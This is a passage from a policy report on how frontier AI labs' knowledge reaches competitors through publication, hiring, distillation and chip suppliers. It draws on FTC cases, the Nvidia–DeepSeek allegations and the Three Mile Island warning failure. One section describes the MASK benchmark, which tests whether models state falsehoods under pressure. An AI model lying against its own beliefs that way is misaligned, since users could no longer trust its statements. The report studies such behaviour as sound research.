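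Patents provide a more direct, though incomplete, record of who uses whose knowledge. Applicants for American patents must cite earlier inventions that they know are relevant. In *Creative Construction*, Fadeev (2024) matched citations between publicly traded US companies, for patents granted between 2001 and 2014, with records of the companies' business relationships. About 76% of the citations came from business partners. Supplier and customer relationships accounted for 39% of those, or about 30% of the total. In an extreme case from outside this sample, an IBM patent received 218 citations, 94% of them from Amkor, an IBM supplier.

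Fadeev argues that most patent citations reflect deliberate sharing, not the involuntary spillovers that economists often take them to show. The most heavily cited patents granted in 2014 received an average of 77% of their citations from a single company, whereas citations should come from many companies if the knowledge in a published patent were equally useful to everyone. Similar technology does not seem to fully explain why partners cite each other, because other companies with similar patents cited them much less. Inventors who had often cited a particular patent also cited it much less after moving to another company, which suggests that their access to the knowledge depended on their employer's relationships.

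The results are mildly reassuring for labs, since companies seem to have considerable control over who learns from them. But Fadeev notes that a supplier can use one customer's knowledge to serve others, and citations would miss much of this in the chip industry, where companies rely more on secrecy than on patents. The number of partners citing a typical company fell by 42% between 2001 and 2014. He attributes the fall to companies combining patents with trade secrets, which makes the remaining knowledge flows harder to measure.

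### How long a lead lasts in AI

Patents are little help in measuring how knowledge spreads between AI labs, because labs can copy each other long before a patent is granted. Researchers instead usually record when one developer reaches a given score on a set of tests and when another matches it.

*How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, a November 2024 report by the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight models had taken 5 to 22 months to match the best closed ones, depending on the test. In October 2025 Epoch repeated the comparison with an index that combines many tests and found an average lag of about three months. A separate estimate from January 2026 put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This lag is longer than the three-month one for open models, probably because the American company Meta released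 many of the best open models in the earlier part of that period.

A three-month lead is short compared with the time some safety work might take. It is half the six months in the earlier example of a lab that must finish making a system safe before releasing it. In Gan's model, a three-month head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by only about 1.25.

These lags differ from the time knowledge takes to spread. A rival may understand a method immediately but lack the chips to use it. Epoch's 2024 report found that the largest open models trailed the largest closed ones by about 15 months in training compute. Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests, which makes the models look closer to the leader than they are. Finally, each lag is counted from the date a company releases a model, although the company may have been using it internally for months.

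Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a useful test of how knowledge spreads between competitors because one company clearly released the first prominent example. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published graphs showing that the model improved with more training and with more time to work on each answer. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

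| Developer | First comparable release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 14 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 weeks |

DeepSeek followed its preview with the full R1 model in January 2025, 19 weeks after o1-preview. R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 high school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. Some rivals had probably begun similar work before o1-preview came out in September, since Reuters had reported on OpenAI's reasoning project in July. The table therefore shows how long OpenAI was alone in the market, but the rivals' research may have taken longer.

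### How rivals catch up

Rivals can gain a lab's knowledge by reading its publications, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers, learning through a shared supplier or making the same discovery independently. Each route leaves different evidence, and several usually operate at once.

Publication is the easiest way to trace how knowledge spreads. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper explaining how it had trained the model, and other researchers soon used the same methods. Moonshot published a broadly similar approach within days of DeepSeek's paper, too soon to have copied it. Both companies may have reached the method independently after OpenAI showed that large-scale reinforcement learning worked.

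The effect of hiring is well documented in other industries. Jasjit Singh and Ajay Agrawal found in *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011) that when a company hired an inventor, its use of that person's earlier inventions rose by 219% on average. Almost half of the increase came from the inventor building on their own work. This is compatible with Fadeev's finding that inventors stop citing certain patents when they move, because he looked at other people's inventions that they had used in their old jobs. People apparently take their own ideas with them more easily than their former employer's access to its partners. AI researchers often move between labs, so hiring could account for much of the spread of knowledge between them, although nobody has published a comparable estimate for frontier labs.

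### What distillation can and can't copy

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A competitor that can collect enough outputs can do this without knowing how the original developer trained its model.

Early results suggested that the technique was limited. In 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Arnav Gudibande and colleagues, reported that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks those answers didn't cover.

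Distillation worked much better for reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared two ways of improving a small model, a 32-billion-parameter one from Alibaba. Large-scale reinforcement learning, the process that had made R1 strong, brought the small model to 47% on the mathematics competition, while training on examples produced with R1 brought it to 72.6%.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere needed far fewer examples. In *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, published in early 2025, they trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning taken from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia chips. The model scored about 57% on the same competition, compared with about 45% for o1-preview. But the team started with a capable model that had cost much more to train, and they tested mainly on mathematics and science, so the result does not mean that anyone can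 copy a frontier model for a few dollars.

It is difficult to tell how much leading developers have relied on distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models' outputs. DeepSeek later said it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on such outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Those figures measure attempts to collect data and can't show how much worse the three companies' models would have been without it.

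### Why nobody has isolated the supplier's role

No published study appears to separate what AI labs learn through chip suppliers from what they learn in other ways. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies and found that rivals generally knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. He listed suppliers among several channels, along with staff moves, conferences and conversations between engineers, but didn't estimate how much each contributed.

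Almost every frontier lab has bought chips from Nvidia, which leaves few labs to compare its customers with. A researcher could instead test whether labs become more alike after they start sharing another supplier, such as Google or Amazon. But a lab usually signs such a contract when it is growing quickly and hiring from competitors, so it would be hard to separate the effect of sharing a supplier from the effects of growth and hiring. Legitimate technical help from suppliers could also make labs more alike, even though it need not include anything learned from another customer. For example, Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek train its models more efficiently, according to the chair of a US congressional committee.

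Timing might be a better test of whether methods reach rivals through suppliers. Competitors can't distill a model until they have access to it, and labs usually publish at or after release. A supplier may hear about a method a year or more earlier, when the lab explains what its future chips need to do. If rivals repeatedly adopted unusual methods before the lab that developed them had released anything, public information would be a less likely explanation. Investigators would still have to rule out staff moves and independent discovery, probably by examining internal records.

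Leaks from suppliers could matter even though rivals in AI catch up quickly after a release, because a supplier may learn of a method long before then. For example, a lab might explain a method to its supplier in January 2027 and release a model that uses it in January 2028. If rivals normally need three months to catch up, they will do so in April 2028. A leak from the supplier could let them start as early as January 2027, 15 months before that. Even a rare leak of this kind could matter more than several months of faster copying after release.

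### Do safety scores track capability?

A lab that wants to share safety research without helping a competitor build stronger models needs to know how closely safety and capability are related. The first large statistical test of this relationship was *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability improvements as safety progress.

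The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that best captured the differences between models. This single capability score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation:

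ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbors, ρ is 0.9. A value near zero means that the two rankings have little relation to each other, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and similarly high for ETHICS, which tests moral judgments. It was much weaker for tests of whether users could trick a model into giving harmful answers. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models were clearly less safe because they had more of that knowledge.

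A high correlation between capability and safety scores means that a lab can raise its safety score by building a stronger model, but it does not mean that giving a competitor a safety method will make the competitor's model stronger. Larger models may do better on TruthfulQA because they know more facts, while a particular method for reducing false statements may add nothing to their knowledge. To find out whether a safety method also improves capability, researchers have to test a model's capability before and after applying the method.

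In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced a method for removing dangerous knowledge and applied it to a small open model. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 64% to 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on a broad test of academic knowledge fell only from 58% to 57%. A competitor that received this method would gain a safety tool but no obvious capability, although other researchers later recovered most of the removed knowledge by training the model on just ten unrelated examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, by contrast, also made models more useful to customers.

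In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues tried to separate honesty from accuracy more carefully than earlier tests of truthfulness, which mostly checked whether a model's answers were correct. MASK first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then pressures it to say something else, for example by telling it to act as a company's spokesperson. A model that is wrong but sincere counts as honest. Across 30 models, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest. Research that improves performance on a test like this is less likely to be capability research labeled as safety research, but a lab would still have to check each method before assuming it could share it with a supplier without losing a competitive advantage.

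## What investigators found about suppliers and customers' secrets

Internal records could show whether a chip supplier has passed one lab's secrets to another. Companies seldom publish these records, but government investigators can demand them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer written questions and hand over documents under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

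Companies' internal records can contradict what they say in public. FTC staff read internal documents from five companies for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). One company had publicly described its investment in an AI lab and the lab's promise to buy its cloud services as separate deals, but the documents suggested that more than one of the companies saw such investments and purchases as linked.

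Most official documents on this subject contain allegations or observations, which are weaker than findings. When the FTC files a complaint, it states what it hopes to prove, and a company that settles usually admits nothing. FTC staff and members of Congress can describe what they have read, but they can't rule that anyone broke the law. No judge decided whether the government was right in any of the five inquiries below.

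| Inquiry | Type of document | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1998–1999 | Complaint, then settlement | Intel changed its conduct but admitted no violation |
| Broadcom and Brocade, 2017 | Complaint and settlement | Broadcom agreed to build an information firewall |
| Nvidia and Arm, 2021 | Complaint | The companies abandoned the deal before trial |
| Cloud companies and AI labs, 2025 | Staff report | Staff did not assess whether anyone broke the law |
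| Nvidia and DeepSeek, 2026 | Letter from a committee chair | The chair asked for stricter export rules |

### Intel's disputes with three customers

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of Intel Corporation* (1998) was mainly about information that a supplier gives its customers. In the 1990s, Intel accounted for about 80% of worldwide sales of general-purpose microprocessors. It gave computer makers technical details and samples of new chips before release, under non-disclosure agreements, so that they could have new computers ready when the chips went on sale. The complaint accused Intel of cutting off this access for three customers to make them license their patents to it.

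Compaq, then the world's largest maker of personal computers, was Intel's largest customer. In November 1994 it sued a competitor, Packard Bell, for using its patented technology. Intel, which had supplied the parts in question, joined the case on Packard Bell's side. The FTC alleged that Intel then withheld information that Compaq needed to design computers around Intel's newest chips. Intel and Compaq signed a patent license in January 1996.

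Digital Equipment Corporation bought Intel's chips but also made a faster processor of its own, the Alpha. In May 1997 it sued Intel for infringing ten patents. Intel demanded its documents and prototypes back. According to the FTC, Intel also staged the public removal of a Digital employee from an industry meeting. Digital and Intel settled that November and licensed their patents to each other.

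Intergraph made workstations for engineers and designers, and by 1996 it used Intel processors in all of them. Intergraph refused to let Intel use its patents for free, and the FTC alleged that Intel responded by cutting off Intergraph's access to technical information. Intel also allegedly failed to tell Intergraph about a bug it had already found in a chip Intergraph was buying, then interfered when Intergraph sought help from another company. Intergraph had to redesign, remake and retest an entire motherboard.

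The bug is the part of the case most relevant to safety. It seems to have caused delays rather than danger, but a supplier could do much more harm by withholding news of a security flaw in the same way. AI labs depend on their suppliers to warn them about such flaws.

The FTC argued that Intel's conduct harmed competition as well as the three customers. A computer model might sell for only six months, so a customer that received information a few months late could lose much of its profit. Customers that expected to lose control of their inventions would also have less reason to invent anything that might challenge Intel.

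The FTC added in *Intel Corp.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment and Commissioner Statements* (1999) that Intel could act as a "conduit" for technology between computer makers. Intel sold motherboards to many of them, so once it had a license to Compaq's inventions, it could build those inventions into parts for Compaq's competitors. This is close to the central worry about AI chip suppliers, but Compaq's inventions were patented, so anyone could read about them. The companies were arguing over who could use the technology, whereas a lab would also worry about who knew of it.

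### What Intel agreed to, and its defense

Intel and the FTC settled in March 1999, just before trial. The settlement barred Intel for ten years from withholding chips or routine technical information from a customer over a patent dispute. The FTC presumed that six months' notice before a chip's release was enough. That would be too short for an AI lab that plans a model around a chip two years before the chip arrives.

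Intel could still withhold information in several situations:

- The customer was asking a court to stop Intel from selling the chip in question.
- The customer had broken an agreement about using or disclosing Intel's information.
- Intel was not giving the information to other customers either.
- The customer had not designed the relevant type of computer, or shown plans to, within the past year.

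The order did not treat information about flaws separately, so a customer that sued to block a chip could apparently lose access to bug reports about it. Intel could also require a customer that designed competing processors to keep Intel's information from the staff who designed them. Nvidia could reasonably ask the same of OpenAI and Anthropic now that both are working on their own chips.

Intel denied breaking antitrust law and said the case was about intellectual property disputes outside the FTC's authority, according to CNNMoney's *Intel answers FTC charges* (1998). The economist Carl Shapiro, Intel's expert witness in the case, later explained its defense more fully in *The FTC's Challenge to Intel's Cross-Licensing Practices* (2002). He wrote that the US had issued more than 25,000 microprocessor patents between 1988 and 1998, and that Intel could not check a new chip against all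 of them, partly because patent applications were secret until granted. A patent holder could therefore wait until Intel had spent billions of dollars on a chip and then ask a court to stop its sale.

Intel responded to this threat with a policy it called "IP for IP". It shared its secrets with companies that let it use their patents, and stopped sharing with those that sued. Shapiro also pointed out that Intel never refused to sell its processors to the three customers.

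The FTC had trouble showing that Intel's policy discouraged innovation. Shapiro reports that IBM, Sun, Hewlett-Packard and Digital all testified that the policy had not reduced their research. AMD and Sun bought no processors from Intel, so Intel could not have used the policy to punish them. The FTC's economist said the effects would take about ten years to appear. Shapiro was not neutral, but testimony from Intel's competitors is harder to dismiss than his own opinion.

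The outcome of Intergraph's private lawsuit also weakened the FTC's theory. Intergraph won a court order in April 1998 that made Intel resume sharing information, but an appeals court ruled for Intel in November 1999. The court saw no likely harm to competition in microprocessors because Intergraph did not compete with Intel in that market. By the same reasoning, an AI lab that only buys chips would have a weaker antitrust case against a supplier that cut it off than a lab that also designs them. Intel still paid Intergraph $300 million in 2002 to settle a claim over Intergraph's patents.

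The FTC made the settlement order final by three votes to one. Orson Swindle, the dissenting commissioner, doubted that Intel had monopoly power or that its conduct had hurt consumers. He also expected the order to be hard to enforce, because it banned Intel from withholding information only when it did so for a particular reason, which Intel was unlikely to write down. The other three commissioners acknowledged that the charges were "allegations, not proven facts", but thought them consistent with common sense and with what the agency knew about the industry.

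Labs would face Swindle's enforcement problem with AI chips too. If a lab receives a new chip's specifications three months after a competitor does, the supplier may be punishing it, favoring a larger customer or running late. Even under the FTC's order, Intel could give some customers more or earlier information for a joint venture or another legitimate purpose.

### How the Broadcom firewall worked

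In 2017 the FTC reviewed Broadcom's plan to buy Brocade for $5.9 billion. Brocade and Cisco were the only two companies that made fibre channel switches, which move data between servers and storage in data centers. Broadcom supplied the specialized chips in Cisco's switches and had extensive access to Cisco's confidential plans. After the merger, it would own Cisco's only competitor in that market. The FTC alleged that Broadcom could use what it knew about Cisco to restrain competition or slow innovation.

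Broadcom agreed to build a firewall. The table below lists the main terms, drawn from the FTC's case summary and The Register's *FTC approves Broadcom Brocade buy* (2017).

| Part of the firewall | What Broadcom had to do | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on use | Use Cisco's secrets only to design, make and sell fibre channel chips for Cisco | Stop Brocade from copying or anticipating Cisco's products |
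| Separate premises | House the group that served Cisco in its own facilities | Prevent casual contact with Brocade's staff |
| Separate computer system | Let only authorized people open the group's files | Prevent browsing and record who has access |
| Outside monitor | Accept a monitor for five years, which the FTC could extend by up to five more | Check that Broadcom followed the other rules |

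The rules on premises and computers made it harder for the wrong people to see a secret, but some of Broadcom's engineers had to know Cisco's plans to do their jobs. The limit on use is the most important term because it restricted what those engineers could do with that knowledge.

This rule suits a chip that a supplier makes for one customer, such as OpenAI's Jalapeño. OpenAI could forbid Broadcom from using OpenAI's plans for anything else. The rule is much harder to apply to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, because the supplier sells the same chip to several labs and uses it for its own models. If Anthropic persuades Amazon to add memory to Trainium, Amazon's own researchers benefit too, although a firewall could keep them from learning why Anthropic wanted it.

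The FTC had strong leverage over Broadcom because it could try to block the merger. It rarely has as much leverage over ordinary supply contracts and small investments. Broadcom now works on chips for both Google and OpenAI, and any firewall between those two projects probably depends on its contracts with those companies.

### Do firewalls hold?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firewall works. Someone who misuses a secret usually tries to hide it, and outside monitors normally report to the FTC in confidence. In a 2017 review of merger remedies from 2006 to 2012, the FTC judged the handful of remedies for mergers between suppliers and customers successful. But it counted a remedy as a success if competition held up, which could happen even if some information had crossed a firewall.

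Amazon's experience as a retailer is less reassuring. Amazon forbids its staff from using private data about individual sellers to develop its own-brand products, but in April 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing former employees and internal documents, that staff had done so. Amazon said this would break its rules and opened an internal investigation. In December 2022 it promised the European Commission not to use sellers' private data to compete with them. The Commission accepted the promise without ruling that Amazon had broken the law.

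The reports concerned household products, and Amazon's chip division may be stricter. Anthropic also has far more power than a small seller to demand protection and verify that it gets it. But the conflict of interest is similar, because Amazon competes with businesses that depend on it and give it confidential information. An internal policy without an outside monitor seems much weaker than what Broadcom accepted.

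Regulators' conditions can also fail. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included continuing to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, but did not say which ones. By then, US export controls had stopped Nvidia from selling many of its products in China, so the dispute may be unrelated to confidential information.

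### Why Nvidia's rivals feared losing Arm

Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy Arm for $40 billion. Arm designs processor technology that other companies license and build into their own chips. It had more than a thousand licensees, some of which competed with Nvidia. Constantine Cannon's *FTC Seeks to Maintain the Neutrality of the Switzerland* explains that Arm was known as the "Switzerland" of the industry because it licensed its technology to everyone.

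In December 2021 the FTC filed a complaint to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm. It said that Nvidia's competitors routinely had to share sensitive information with Arm to get technical support. According to Skadden's *FTC Sues To Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021), the FTC thought Nvidia could use this information to adjust its own plans. It also thought that licensees who feared this might tell Arm less, in what it called a "critical loss of trust in Arm", and that the technology would then improve more slowly.

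The second kind of harm doesn't require any misuse, much as in the hold-up models of Allain and colleagues. The FTC applied this idea to real companies, but it was still predicting the effects of a merger that had not happened. Its complaint is evidence that regulators take the fear of leaks seriously, but not that Nvidia had misused anything.

Nvidia argued that there was no real conflict because most of its graphics processors used a different architecture from Arm's, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). It also promised to keep licensing Arm's technology to everyone. Neither argument fully addresses the FTC's concern. The complaint concerned three markets where Nvidia did use Arm's technology: driver-assistance chips, advanced networking chips and processors for cloud computing. And a company that licenses its technology to a competitor can still learn from what that competitor tells it.

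Wilson Sonsini's *FTC Sues NVIDIA to Block ARM Acquisition* notes that regulators in Europe had similar worries. The UK's competition authority had already decided in August 2021 that promises from Nvidia about its future behavior would not be enough. Nvidia and Arm abandoned the deal in February 2022, so no court tested the FTC's claims or Nvidia's replies.

The FTC had accepted a firewall from Broadcom, which needed to protect one customer's information about one type of product, but Arm would have needed to protect information from many licensees across several markets. The FTC also alleged that Nvidia would discourage Arm from developing technology that conflicted with Nvidia's interests. A firewall could not have prevented this, because Nvidia would still have decided what Arm worked on. AI labs face both problems with Google and Amazon, which learn their customers' plans and choose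 which features go into their next chips.

### What cloud companies learned from AI labs

The FTC's 2025 staff report is the most detailed official account of what AI labs tell companies that design chips. In January 2024, the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their agreements, their reasons for making them, records of regular meetings and internal analyses of competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024. Staff combined it with public sources and hid or anonymized anything that might reveal a trade secret.

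The three cloud companies all design AI chips and train their own models. Staff found that the companies had gained direct access to details of the labs' models and to the labs' methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two partners might share. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training a model, so these insights would be capability research that is very valuable to a competitor.

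At least one agreement let employees join teams at the other company, where they might spend most of their working time. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and know-how. A firewall based on separate computer systems would do little to limit this exchange, since the arrangement was meant to help people learn from each other.

At least one cloud company also had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Labs complain about this practice, known as distillation, when competitors do it without permission. Staff did not say whether the partner had agreed to this use.

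Suppliers also learned about the labs' plans by designing chips with them. One supplier called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" that showed what AI systems would need from its hardware. A participant in one partnership estimated that designing chips together had improved customers' performance per dollar. These accounts are among the clearest signs that the exchanges helped suppliers make better hardware, although the companies were judging their own work.

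The cloud companies also received business information. One saw weekly revenue trends and news about its partner's customers. Because the companies sell access to many developers' models through their cloud services, they can see which models customers use most. At least one made business decisions using such usage figures, comparing its own models with other developers' models. Labs can reveal competitively sensitive information this way without explaining any research.

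Some of the cloud companies wanted this access partly to compete better. One called its partnership a "bridge" to use until its own model was good enough. Another hoped to learn more quickly "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models". This phrase may well refer to methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed partly for alignment. If so, the company wanted to learn a safety-relevant method mainly for building products.

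The labs knew that their cloud partners might use their research to compete with them. One cloud company wrote that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it, and the danger of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research appears in another document.

### What the study could not establish

The staff report is good evidence that cloud companies had access to sensitive information and wanted to use it, but much weaker evidence of harm. Staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally, and that a proper analysis would need information from other companies in the market. Much of the access also came from agreements the labs had signed in return for money and computing power. A partner that uses its rights under such an agreement has not leaked anything, even if the lab later regrets the deal.

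Readers usually can't tell which partnership a finding describes. When staff wrote that "at least one" company did something, they could have meant all three or only Microsoft. This matters because the partnerships differed. Microsoft had unusually broad rights to OpenAI's technology, while Anthropic had two competing partners. The study did not cover Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom, and its evidence ends before Anthropic's much larger chip agreements of 2025 and 2026.

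The FTC didn't ask specifically about information firewalls in any of its five requests, so its study can't show how well the companies protected each other's secrets. The report's main list of sensitive information covers models, development methods, chip designs, finances and customer data. It doesn't mention safety research, though some probably falls under development methods. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security.

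The FTC's staff were concerned that a cloud company could use this information to compete with the lab that supplied it, and could also gain an advantage over cloud companies that had no such partner. If labs shared the same information with more cloud companies, that advantage would shrink, but more companies could use the information to compete with the labs. A firewall between a company's cloud staff and its model developers would reduce both problems, but it would also prevent some useful learning.

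Lina Khan, the FTC's chair at the time, went further than her staff, saying in the FTC's announcement that the partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak supported the report only in part, concurring and dissenting in a statement by Ferguson that Holyoak joined (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). President Trump made Ferguson chair three days after the FTC published the report, so his reservations mattered for what the agency did next. Mackowski, Wise and Liberatore (2025), in *FTC Report On AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, treated the report and the accompanying statements as a guide to how the new leadership would approach AI.

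When the inquiry began in January 2024, Microsoft said that partnerships between independent companies promote competition and speed up innovation. Google said it hoped the FTC would draw attention to companies that lock in their customers. In these replies, both companies discussed competition in general and neither explained how it handles a lab's secrets.

Other investigations have not settled whether the exchange of information was harmful. The UK's competition authority looked at all three partnerships but did not have to decide this, because the deals did not qualify for a merger investigation and it closed its cases. In the US, Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses. That investigation continued under Ferguson. Investigators in such a case can ask what employees did with a partner's information,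 which the 2025 study did not establish.

### Nvidia's help for DeepSeek

The most direct official allegation that an AI chip supplier gave a lab technical help came from the House Select Committee on China (2026). In January 2026, it released a letter from its Republican chair, John Moolenaar, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Moolenaar wrote that records the committee had requested from Nvidia showed that Nvidia staff had helped the Chinese lab DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently on H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to comply with an early version of US export controls, and the US later restricted it too.

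Moolenaar supported this with two quotations from Nvidia's records. One credited the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The other gave the computing time for training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, as 2.788 million chip-hours. That equals about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

Both quotations are weaker evidence than they look because they match, word for word, sentences in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, where the lab described its own work. Nvidia's staff may have been summarizing that report. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) attributed the co-design phrase to Nvidia, which makes it sound like an admission. Nvidia's engineers may well have given substantial help, but Moolenaar quoted no record of what they told DeepSeek.

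The records also show that Nvidia learned from DeepSeek. Nvidia considered packaging DeepSeek's model as a product for business customers, and it used R1 to write some of the small programs that run attention calculations on its chips. Any customer could benefit from better versions of these programs. But DeepSeek had released R1's weights publicly, so Nvidia did not need any secrets to do this.

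Moolenaar quoted Nvidia as saying that its relationship with DeepSeek was meant "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". In other words, labs that use Nvidia's chips well attract more users and help it find improvements. Nvidia also responded publicly to Moolenaar's claim that DeepSeek's models had ended up in military systems, saying that China's military has plenty of domestic chips and no reason to depend on American technology. That response does not address what Nvidia's engineers taught DeepSeek.

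Moolenaar accused DeepSeek of stealing from American AI companies, but he did not allege that it did so through Nvidia or that Nvidia gave it another lab's secrets. He wrote that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate customer "deserving of standard technical support", and that no public information at the time indicated that DeepSeek was a military contractor. He was arguing for strict enforcement of a new rule on selling H200 chips to China, and Nvidia's ordinary customer support was damaging enough for that argument.

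Ordinary support can still pass knowledge between competitors. An engineer who has spent months speeding up training at one lab will know which approaches work when helping the next. Much of this is general expertise that Nvidia also puts into its public manuals and software, and customers pay for it partly because Nvidia has seen so many systems. The advice becomes a leak when it includes a method that one lab developed and kept confidential. To find out whether that happened with DeepSeek, investigators would need to know which labs the engineers had worked with before, what methods they recommended, and whether anyone had already published those methods.

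## Case histories of safety warnings held by suppliers

A supplier can do harm by withholding information from its customers, as well as by sharing too much with their rivals. When a product fails at one company, the supplier may be the only one that knows both what went wrong and who else has bought the same product. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a reactor supplier had an accurate warning but did not send it to its customers. In 2017 chip makers learned of serious flaws in most modern processors and told some customers months before others.

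### The warning that stopped inside Babcock & Wilcox

On September 24, 1977, a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio with a reactor from Babcock & Wilcox (B&W). The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the reactor's cooling water at a high enough pressure not to boil. With the valve open, the pressure fell and water elsewhere in the system began to boil. The steam pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level in the tank rose even though the system was losing water overall. The operators had been trained never to let the tank fill up. When they saw the level rising, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that were replacing what had leaked.

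They were lucky. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and after about 20 minutes an operator realized the valve was open and closed a second valve behind it.

On March 28, 1979, the same type of failure happened in another B&W reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which was running at 97% of full power. The operators misread the pressurizer in the same way and cut the flow from the emergency pumps within minutes. The leak continued for two hours and 22 minutes, and about half of the core melted.

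Engineers at B&W had understood the mistake at Davis-Besse well before then. Joseph Kelly, who had visited the plant, wrote to several managers on November 1, 1977, to propose guidance for all of B&W's customers. A colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. Kelly then turned to Bert Dunn, who managed the group analyzing emergency cooling. In a memo of February 9, 1978, Dunn wrote that fuel damage would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if the reactor had been at full power. He proposed that operators should stop the emergency pumps only once the low-pressure backup system was running steadily or the reactor's pressure and temperature had returned to normal.

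Dunn's group could not send instructions to customers itself. B&W's customer service group could, but it worried that leaving the pumps on might fill the whole system with water and damage it. In August 1978 Donald Hallman, a manager in customer service, asked about this in writing. He addressed the question to Bruce Karrasch, who headed the group responsible for making the plant's systems work together. Hallman still had no written answer when the accident happened almost eight months later.

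Nobody at B&W seems to have decided to keep the warning secret. President Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the accident. According to its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the warning "fell between the cracks", and passing it on could have prevented the accident. The commission also found that valves of this type had stuck open nine times before, and that B&W had not told its customers. After the accident, B&W and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) got the missing guidance to operators within a week.

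Other organizations besides B&W had the information. The Tennessee Valley Authority had ordered B&W reactors, and one of its engineers, Carlyle Michelson, worked out that the pressurizer level could mislead operators. TVA sent B&W his report in April 1978. An NRC employee had made a similar point in an internal memo that January. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, took his concerns about Davis-Besse to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations and found that the NRC had known about many of the underlying deficiencies for some time. Telling more organizations would therefore not have helped much unless one of them was responsible for telling the operators.

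### What the law required of B&W

US law already required nuclear suppliers to report defects. The NRC had issued the rule, known as Part 21, in June 1977, three months before the incident at Davis-Besse. In the version in force in January 2026, NRC's *Part 21—Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (1977) sets out these steps:

- A company that finds a safety-related part departing from its specification has 60 days to work out whether this could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the NRC an interim report.
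- A supplier that lacks the ability to judge the hazard must tell the affected buyers within five working days so that they can do it.
- If there is a defect, a senior officer must hear of it within five working days. That person then has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to report in writing.

The written report must include how many of the parts are in use, where they are, and any advice the supplier is giving buyers. Suppliers must also record who bought each part and keep those records for ten years. Because the NRC makes these reports public, a supplier can't easily choose which customers learn about a defect.

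The details of Part 21 may change. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes a rewrite of the agency's rules that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 21 among the rules that a proposal on very small reactors would affect.

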